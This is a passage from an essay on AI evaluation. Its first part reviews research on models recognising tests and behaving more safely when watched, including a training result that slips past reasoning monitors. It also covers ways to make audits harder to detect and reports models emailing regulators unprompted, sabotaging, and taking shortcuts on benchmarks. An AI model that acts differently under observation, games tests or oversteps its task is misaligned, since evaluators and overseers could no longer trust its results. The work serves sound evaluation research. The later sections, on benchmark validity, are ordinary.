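Some of the evidence is correlational. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models tend to behave more safely when they mention being tested. Awareness could be making them careful, but blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and invite refusals, so the correlation could appear even if awareness had no effect. Williams and colleagues' monitors classified such remarks as influencing GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. This finding also relies on interpreting what the model wrote, and nobody had varied the model's awareness to measure its effect.

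Other researchers have edited the models' written reasoning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted or removed thoughts about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed how often models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts caused the model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on one benchmark. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed them in several open models, the answers changed little or not at all. These experiments test the causal effect of written thoughts, so they cannot show what a model does when it recognises a test without writing that it has.

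A third group changed models' internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened a pattern associated with test awareness, and safety-related behaviour shifted, though the size and direction of the shift differed between models. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that the pattern for awareness may overlap with the pattern that makes a model refuse. Researchers who weaken the awareness pattern may then reduce refusals directly and mistakenly attribute the change to awareness.

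Feng and colleagues separated these effects in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They marked the sentences in which it said that it might be in a test. For each neuron, a single unit of the model's internal activity, they compared average activity in those sentences, $\mu_V$, with average activity in the rest of the same reasoning, $\mu_O$, and divided by the spread $s$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_V - \mu_O}{s}$$

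They then held the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences, in either direction, at their ordinary average while the model worked. Across QwQ-32B and three versions of the model OLMo 3, the rate of mentions had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, and this cut it to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Accuracy on tests of general ability did not change.

In QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests, even in runs where the model had said nothing about a test. The loss of written remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of this drop. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of tests stayed rare. So roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness came from the intervention acting directly on refusal. Unspoken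 recognition of a test may explain some of the rest, but measuring it would require a reliable probe, and Donnelly and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether one exists.

After Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, the models scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning tests. This is the most troubling of the causal results for people who rely on benchmarks, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong.

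The experiments show that $r_1$ and $r_0$ differ for some models and some behaviours, but the size of the difference varies too much for a standard correction. Most of the experiments test refusals and similar behaviour, so they provide little evidence of whether a model would hide a more serious fault.

### Mistaking real systems for a test

A model can also mistake something real for part of a test. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that models under test had acted on real outside systems. If a model recognised that the systems were real and carried on, its actions are strong evidence of what it would do when it recognised that real people would be affected, but they are weak evidence if it mistook the systems for part of the exercise. To tell which happened, investigators would need the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, asking a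 model in a separate interaction does not establish what it recognised in the original one.

Even a model that is good at telling tests from real use will usually be wrong when it suspects a test, because real use is much more common than testing. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a model's interactions is a test, and that the model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, like OpenAI's detector. In 100,000 interactions, it would identify 99 tests and mistake about 5,375 real conversations for tests. Fewer than 2% of its suspicions would be right, so if it became careless whenever it suspected a test, nearly all of its carelessness would occur in real conversations.

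### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can try to reduce $a$ by making the test more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of improving Petri's audits. In critique refinement, Petri's auditor, the model that plays the user and the tools, takes more trouble over each of its actions:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of what it will do next.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each version for anything that looks like a test, and the auditor rewrites it. This happens twice.
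3. After each rewrite, a copy of the tested model chooses whichever version looks more like real use.
4. The four winners compete in pairs until one is left, and the audit continues with that one.

The other method, called DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code and intercepts its messages, so the system prompt and tools are the product's own, not imitations.

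To measure the improvement, the researchers showed the tested model an audit and a record of real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

| Model | Petri alone, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Petri alone, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
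| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding scenarios, combining the methods gave the highest rate for every model. There were few scenarios, so only the gains from DISH for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

Critique refinement uses much more computing, so the researchers also tried using a similar amount to run longer Petri audits, with up to 235 turns instead of 30, and picked the most realistic branch. For Sonnet 4.6 on a smaller set of scenarios, that branch reached 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. The longer audits did uncover more worrying behaviour, and Ahlqvist and colleagues consider them better for finding faults in current models, which seem to game tests only rarely.

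The tested model serves as critic, selector and final judge, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audits to that model's own judgments. This is partly intended, because the audits are meant to be hard for that model to recognise as tests. But it also gives the model some influence over its own audit. The researchers saw no sign that any model had exploited this. Anthropic employs one of the researchers and supplied most of the computing power.

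Realism also changed what the audits found. In the original audits, GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour came largely from drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic audits no longer created the extreme situations that prompted these steps, and its score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it went along with harmful requests buried in routine work that it would have refused if asked bluntly. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate a problem as well as hide one. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lindner and colleagues (2026), who found almost no sabotage in audits of Google's Gemini agents once the environment was more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave.

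Some of these changes may come from changes in the audits' subject matter. As the audits became more realistic, they also followed their instructions less closely. For GPT-5.5, the audits' score for adherence to instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The gains in realism persisted in audits that stayed close to their instructions, so departing from the instructions does not fully explain the gains.

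### Whether realism can keep pace

More capable models are better at recognising tests, which is a reason for pessimism. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the small model Haiku 4.5 judged Petri's unimproved audits more realistic than real use in 66% of pairs, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Eleven rounds of critique and rewriting raised these figures to 83%, 35% and 11%, so Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, still recognised most of the improved audits as tests.

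Training may make this problem worse. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 mentioned tests substantially more often after its last stage of training, in which it learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, than after earlier stages. Later models may also learn from published tests and papers about them, and the experiment with invented documents shows that such knowledge can affect how a model behaves.

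Optimists can reply that evaluators could build tests from real deployment records instead of inventing a convincing setting. OpenAI's simulated deployments drew about as much suspicion as production, and in its coding simulations a judge could barely tell real continuations from simulated ones. Those simulations had a great advantage over Petri because each began from a real record and had access to the original code and tool results, which left far less to fake. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave Petri only the opening message of each of 50 real coding sessions, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

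Borrowing works only for tasks that people already give to models, however, which often excludes the most dangerous ones. One alternative is to give a model a real job within strict limits. Reflection has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, where it sets prices and finds suppliers, and people must approve its bank transfers. Because the business is real, there is no simulation for Beam to detect. But one small shop provides few observations, and the stakes are low.

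Evaluators could track whether test realism keeps pace with models' ability to recognise tests by re-creating the same kind of real task for each new model, at a fixed cost, and reporting the win rate. If the rate held steady or rose towards 50% as models improved, realism would be keeping pace. If it kept falling, evaluators would have to assume that models recognise most simulated tests.

Even then, recognition would matter only if it changed behaviour. To find out, evaluators could run one set of tasks at several levels of realism and measure how often the model misbehaves at each. If the rate stayed level as the model became less likely to suspect a test, $r_1$ and $r_0$ would be about equal for that fault, and using a recognisable test would distort the result little. If the rate rose, the less realistic tests would have understated the misbehaviour. The requests would have to stay the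 same throughout, or a change of subject could produce the same pattern.

A developer could then compare the most realistic version of the test with its production records. For common faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, a few thousand records might be enough. Sabotage may be so rare that no sample of practical size would include a case. For faults that rare, the developer would have to rely on how the model's behaviour changed as the tests became more realistic.

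## How to tell knowledge of a benchmark from knowledge of the system

Researchers who work with one benchmark for years learn which prompts raise its scores, which items are faulty and roughly how the next model will do. Only some of this knowledge also applies to the systems people use. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that work on computer chess had taught his field mostly about chess programs.

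### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Kronrod was defending his use of expensive computer time to play correspondence chess, according to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011).

Fruit flies are convenient because a generation takes two weeks and a bottle can hold 1,000 flies (McCarthy, 1989, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*). Chess was convenient too, because researchers could compare a program with human players at every level. But geneticists do not experiment on fruit flies to breed better ones (McCarthy, 1989, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*).

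Chess programmers did want better chess programs. McCarthy returned to the subject in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review he published a month after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies to race. They would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

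He named three habits of human players that the leading programs lacked:

- People examine only the promising moves. Early programs did so too, but sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that programs played better if they examined every move.
- People who have seen a move fail in one position will usually dismiss it in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
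- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each before combining them. On a board 32 squares wide, McCarthy argued, humans would play almost as well as usual, but programs of the existing design could not search deeply.

In tournaments, faster computers made up for all three omissions, so programmers had little reason to work on them. In his 1989 draft, McCarthy also blamed sport and commerce, which encouraged programmers to keep their improvements obscure or secret. He proposed contests in which programs would solve set positions while examining as few moves as possible. In 1997 he suggested tournaments with one second per move on identical machines. Under these rules, researchers could no longer win by buying more computing power.

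Ensmenger largely agrees with the complaint. Researchers wrote hundreds of papers and thousands of programs about chess, but he thinks they gained few fundamental insights. Neither he nor McCarthy can show what the field would have learned if it had worked on something else. McCarthy was only partly right about which habits mattered. He thought dividing the board was necessary for Go. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did concentrate on promising moves, but it had no separate procedure for dividing the board.

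### When a measure replaces its object

Management researchers have studied how people lose sight of a goal while working on the measure that stands in for it. For instance, a company that wants loyal customers may track a satisfaction score, and its managers may start to act as though the score were loyalty itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation. In Mäki's terms, the managers have turned a surrogate into a substitute, perhaps without noticing.

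A manager who has fallen into surrogation believes that a higher satisfaction score means the job is done, unlike one who games the score knowing that customers are no happier. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even when pay didn't depend on the measure. Its evidence also supports the theory that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart.

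These experiments studied managers, so applying them to AI developers is an extrapolation. If it holds, a company that pays its researchers for one benchmark score is taking a particular risk, and rewarding several measures would reduce it. Using several benchmarks might not help much, though, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Combining a benchmark score with a count of customer complaints would be better.

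### A criterion and a correction for noise

If a benchmark's scores predict further scores well but predict deployment outcomes no better than a simple baseline, people know the benchmark better than the system it stands for. The baseline could be the previous release's rate of accepted repairs or each system's release date. This comparison is a test of incremental validity, like the one in the commonsense study, but with an outcome from real use.

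Suppose a company uses benchmark scores to forecast each new coding system's score on a second benchmark and the share of its repairs that customers accept. Its forecasts of the second score are off by 2 points on average, compared with 6 for the baseline. Its forecasts of the acceptance rate are off by 7 points on average, the same as the baseline's. By this criterion, the company has learned about benchmarks but hasn't yet learned anything about its customers' results beyond what the baseline provides.

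The comparison needs a correction, because deployment outcomes are usually noisier than scores. Reviewers differ, customers change their minds, and some failures go unreported. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the quantities themselves, and $R_S$ and $R_D$ are the reliabilities of the score and the deployment measure, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

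$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_S\,R_D}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between systems. To estimate it for a deployment measure, a company can split its records randomly into two halves and check how closely the systems' results in one half match their results in the other, allowing for the smaller size of each half.

Suppose the test suite has a reliability of 0.95 and the deployment measure has a reliability of 0.60. Even if the scores tracked deployment perfectly, the highest correlation we could expect to observe would be the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.30 therefore implies a true correlation of about 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. Noise explains some of the weakness of the relationship but not most of it, since the scores would still account for only about 16% of the variation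 in deployment outcomes without it.

The result depends heavily on the reliability of the deployment measure. If that reliability were 0.10, the correlation could be at most about 0.31, so an observed 0.30 would be close to the maximum. A critic who doesn't check the measure's reliability may blame the benchmark for a low correlation caused by careless record-keeping.

The number of systems compared also matters. With 20 systems, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. After correction, the upper end is 0.87, so scores might still track deployment closely. With 200 systems, the corrected interval runs from 0.22 to 0.56, which would rule out such a close relationship. Few companies have close to 200 systems to compare, and outsiders seldom have deployment data, but they can still run several easier tests that can reveal reasons to distrust a score.

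### Removing the input that a task needs

If a model can answer questions about a picture without seeing it, a high score on those questions is poor evidence that it understands pictures. Evaluators can check for this by asking the same questions without the pictures. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models often described the missing image in detail and then answered as if they had seen it.

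Researchers divided each model's accuracy on each benchmark without images by its accuracy with images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. The models' average ratios ranged from 70% to 80%.

These ratios overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 0.71, even though it used no hidden clues. MicroVQA offers five options, so random guessing earns 20%. If we subtract that from both scores, GPT-5.1 keeps about 57% of its advantage over guessing when it can't see the images, which is still a lot.

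Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must contain patterns that give away many of the answers, so a hospital that chose a system by its rank on this test could have ended up with one that cannot process X-rays.

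A model's accuracy without the input depends on how evaluators remove it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark makers often use this instruction to find questions that a model can answer without the image, so they probably miss some.

The researchers also built cleaned benchmarks by dropping every question that any of three models answered correctly without seeing the image. This removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Luck accounts for part of that too, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of the questions. The procedure also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, less than expected from random guessing.

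The order of the models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The reversals involved gaps of about one point on some 430 questions and about two points on some 510, so they could be due to chance. A clearer change came on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared.

Testing a model without the image does not show whether it would use the image if it had one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. To find out, evaluators could swap in an image that makes a different answer correct and see whether the model's answer changes.

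### Writing fresh items of the same kind

If a benchmark score reflects skill, a model should score about as well on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI tested this with GSM1k, a new set of about 1,200 problems similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, but the strongest models of the time lost little.

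*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent check on CORE-Bench Hard. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, gets the code running, and answers questions about the results. The best agents had come close to a perfect score. The researchers built a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, with 39 tasks, ten of them new. They also prepared 19 tasks mostly in fields the original had not covered, such as physics, engineering and economics.

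Scores stayed high on both sets of tasks. On v1.1, the top agent solved every task, and the next four solved 97.4%. On the 19 tasks, twelve configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, scored between 84.2% and 100%. The agents had evidently learned something more general than the answers to the original tasks.

With only 19 tasks, each worth 5.3 points, it is hard to say how much more. Even for an agent that solved all 19, the 95% interval reaches down to 83%. The final selection also favoured the agents somewhat. After the twelve runs, the researchers examined tasks that agents had failed, removed five as faulty and regraded another. This check would not have found faulty tasks that let agents pass wrongly. The researchers had also written the initial pool of tasks at the same time as the original benchmark, so this mainly tests new fields rather than new material.

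A drop in scores on new test items does not prove that models had memorised the old ones. The ImageNet experiment showed that the new items may be slightly harder.

Fresh items written by the same method as the original benchmark also contain any flaws that method introduces. The model that had never seen an X-ray did well on held-out questions because they contained the same giveaways as the training questions. Evaluators who write fresh items should therefore also run them with the input removed.

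### Checking for memorised items

Evaluators can look for memorisation more directly by giving a model the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word, or by measuring the probability it assigns to the exact text. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to lose more accuracy on the new set. The relationship was moderate, so memorisation was probably only one reason for the losses.

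A simpler check is to mention the benchmark's name to the model. Asadi and colleagues found that this alone raised accuracy, and they suspect that models had learned the data sets' patterns and some leaked test questions from the internet. But the name can also help a model that has seen none of the questions, for example if the model infers from it what style of answer to give.

Test designers can sometimes choose material that is unlikely to have leaked. Perrett and colleagues based their data-analysis test on a 2016 competition partly because nobody had publicly released the entrants' code.

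A model can pass every check for memorised items and still lack the skill being tested. The base model for the X-ray experiment came out a year before ReXVQA, so it could not have memorised the benchmark in its original training. It later learned enough from the public questions to beat the radiologists. Checks for copied text do not detect this kind of learning, because the model had learned general patterns rather than particular answers.

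### Auditing the items

An audit examines whether each item has a correct answer, whether a system can reach it, and whether there is an easier route than the one the makers intended. Nadgir and colleagues audited CORE-Bench Hard by reading the logs of what agents did, with help from Docent, a tool that uses language models to flag suspicious steps. They asked different questions about different runs:

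- When an agent failed, had it actually solved the task, so that the grading was wrong?
- When it succeeded, had it run the code properly and made the right calculation?
- In either case, could it have copied the answer from a file left over from an earlier run?

An audit of a 45-task test set found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Many of these problems were hard to notice earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them. An audit therefore goes out of date as systems improve, and the researchers plan to keep updating the suite.

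The audit made it possible to rule out the shortcuts as the main reason for the high scores, because scores did not fall much on v1.1, which corrected the faults.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote good code would fail many of them, but could pass by remembering the project's original fix. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, to address errors in 42% of its problems.

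OpenAI chose problems that models had failed, so its 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the other 362 problems. Problems that models usually pass can also be faulty, for example if their tests accept bad code. To estimate the rate for the whole suite, an evaluator needs a random sample.

Even flawless benchmark items may be unlike anything customers ask for. An auditor checks whether the items match what their makers intended to test, but the makers may have chosen the wrong thing to test.

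### Comparing two suites with the same purpose

If two benchmarks are meant to measure the same ability, systems should do similarly on both. Bisht and colleagues apply this reasoning to CORE-Bench Hard and *ReplicationBench* (2025), in which agents try to replicate astrophysics papers. They cite *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, by Thais, Trotta and colleagues, as documenting contradictory performance on these methodologically similar benchmarks. They infer that at least one of the benchmarks does not measure the intended ability well.

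That inference is too quick, because the harness may differ between the two results. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 26.7% on CORE-Bench Hard with the CORE-Agent harness. Nadgir and colleagues report that the same model, at the same reasoning effort, scored 84.6% with Codex CLI on a corrected version of the benchmark. The corrections may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, since switching GPT-5.4 from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI raised its score from 51.3% to 94.9% on the corrected version alone. A reader who compared one of the low scores with a result from another benchmark could find a contradiction or agreement that came from the harness rather than from what either benchmark measures.

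The two benchmarks may also test different abilities. An agent in CORE-Bench Hard starts with the paper's own code. Some ReplicationBench tasks required very subtle and precise procedures, according to *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, written by one of the benchmark's creators. A system that is good at getting existing code to run but bad at following such procedures could score well on the first benchmark and poorly on the second, and both scores would be accurate.

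For a fair comparison, an evaluator would run the same agents in the same harness on both suites and compare the agents' rankings as well as their scores. Disagreement would mean that the suites measure different abilities or that at least one is faulty, and reading the logs might reveal which. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two suites can share a fault, such as a bias toward tasks with a single numerical answer.

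### Changing the scoring rule

A result that depends on an arbitrary choice in the scoring is largely a fact about the benchmark. To test for this, evaluators rescore the same answers by another reasonable rule. Suppose in 100 runs a system solves 50 tasks properly, fails 30 and reaches the right answer in 20 by a forbidden shortcut. Its success rate is 50% if shortcuts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those runs out.

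METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme example of how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule, and it did not consider them robust. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model. Anyone who quotes one of these figures has to explain why its scoring rule suits the decision at hand.

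Of the 20 data-analysis programs in the study by Perrett and colleagues, 85% would pass if success meant running without a crash, and 40% would pass if it meant matching a middling human entry. One of the competition's measures was how often a program's 95% uncertainty interval contained the true value. By that measure, one of the two worst programs was almost exactly on target. Its typical error was 219 billion standard deviations, but its intervals were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide, so they usually contained the true value and ruled out very few wrong ones.

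Changing the scoring rule sometimes makes little difference. When Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures on CORE-Bench by cause, only three came from rounding or the format of the answer, so more lenient grading would hardly have changed the scores. Scoring the agents' confidence, however, revealed a problem that their success rate did not show. Five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. None of them could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so an agent's confidence would not help a user decide which results to check.

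Rescoring can use only what the test recorded. If the evaluators kept the final answers but threw away the logs, nobody can later apply a rule about shortcuts. Nor can any of the rules show how customers would have judged the work unless someone asks the customers.

### Why a registered forecast tests more

Suppose a coding benchmark passes all of these tests. Models fail its tasks when they cannot see the code, do equally well on fresh tasks, and cannot recite the old ones. Auditors find no faults in the benchmark, a second suite gives similar results, and the scores barely change under other rules. The score is good evidence of how well models repair code faults of this kind under these conditions. But these tests cover only the first half of the criterion, because every comparison was between laboratory results.

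Nadgir and other CORE-Bench researchers ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced the results of 20 papers with or without an agent's help. The agents roughly halved the time people needed, and the true effect may be larger, because a fifth of the unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit. This is direct evidence that agents are useful for this work. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several agents whose scores differ widely to learn whether higher-scoring agents save more time.

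The most direct way to test the link between benchmark results and deployment is for the developer to register a forecast of a stated deployment outcome before release, then score it afterwards against a baseline. For GPT-5.4, for instance, OpenAI's simulation did no better than a forecast of no change, which no audit or set of fresh items could have revealed.

Registering a forecast in advance matters because developers can choose from many deployment outcomes. If a benchmark is unrelated to ten independent outcomes, and a developer tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one apparent relationship is about 40%, compared with 5% if the developer has to name one outcome in advance. Registration also prevents the developer from adjusting the method after seeing the results.

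A forecast can be accurate even if the benchmark score added nothing to it, because developers also know how the last model did and what has changed since. They should therefore make one forecast with the score and another without it. If a forecast is wrong, the test items may be faulty, the product's configuration may differ, or customers may have changed what they ask for. The laboratory tests can help find the cause, since each can confirm or exclude one of these explanations.

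### Testing on a small budget

An outside evaluator, such as a journalist or a small company, can start with the tests that require the least access. The following order assumes that the benchmark's items are public:

| Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Compare published scores on two suites | Both sets of results and a description of the harnesses |
| Change the scoring rule | Published answers or logs |
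| Audit a sample of items | The items and someone who knows the subject |
| Remove the needed input | One extra run of the suite |
| Check for memorised items | Extra runs, and for some methods the model's word probabilities |
| Write fresh items | Many hours of expert work |
| Register a forecast | Outcomes from real use, and time to wait for them |

An audit can begin with an expert checking 50 items drawn at random. If the expert finds no faulty items, the share of faulty items in the whole suite is probably below about 6%. If the expert finds ten, the evaluator has reason to stop relying on small differences between scores.

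Rerunning a suite often costs less than expected. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, runs of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks cost between about $4 and $120 for the models mentioned there. An evaluator could therefore afford to remove an input and rerun the suite, if the benchmark's makers have published the code for running it.

Writing fresh items takes a lot of work. If a system scores about 80% on a 500-item suite, an evaluator needs roughly 500 new items to bring the margin of error on the difference between the old and new scores down to five percentage points. Twenty new items would reveal only a very large drop in the score. A small group may do better to share the work with others and keep the new items private, because developers could train later models on published items.

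It is hard for an outsider to test a developer's claims about all its users with a forecast, but a customer can make a forecast about its own work. Before switching to a new model, a company could write down the acceptance rate that the benchmark implies and, as a baseline forecast, the rate for its current model. It could then compare both with the results of the next 200 requests. One switch would be weak evidence, since either forecast could be closer by luck. If the benchmark's forecast was closer in nine out of ten switches, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time.
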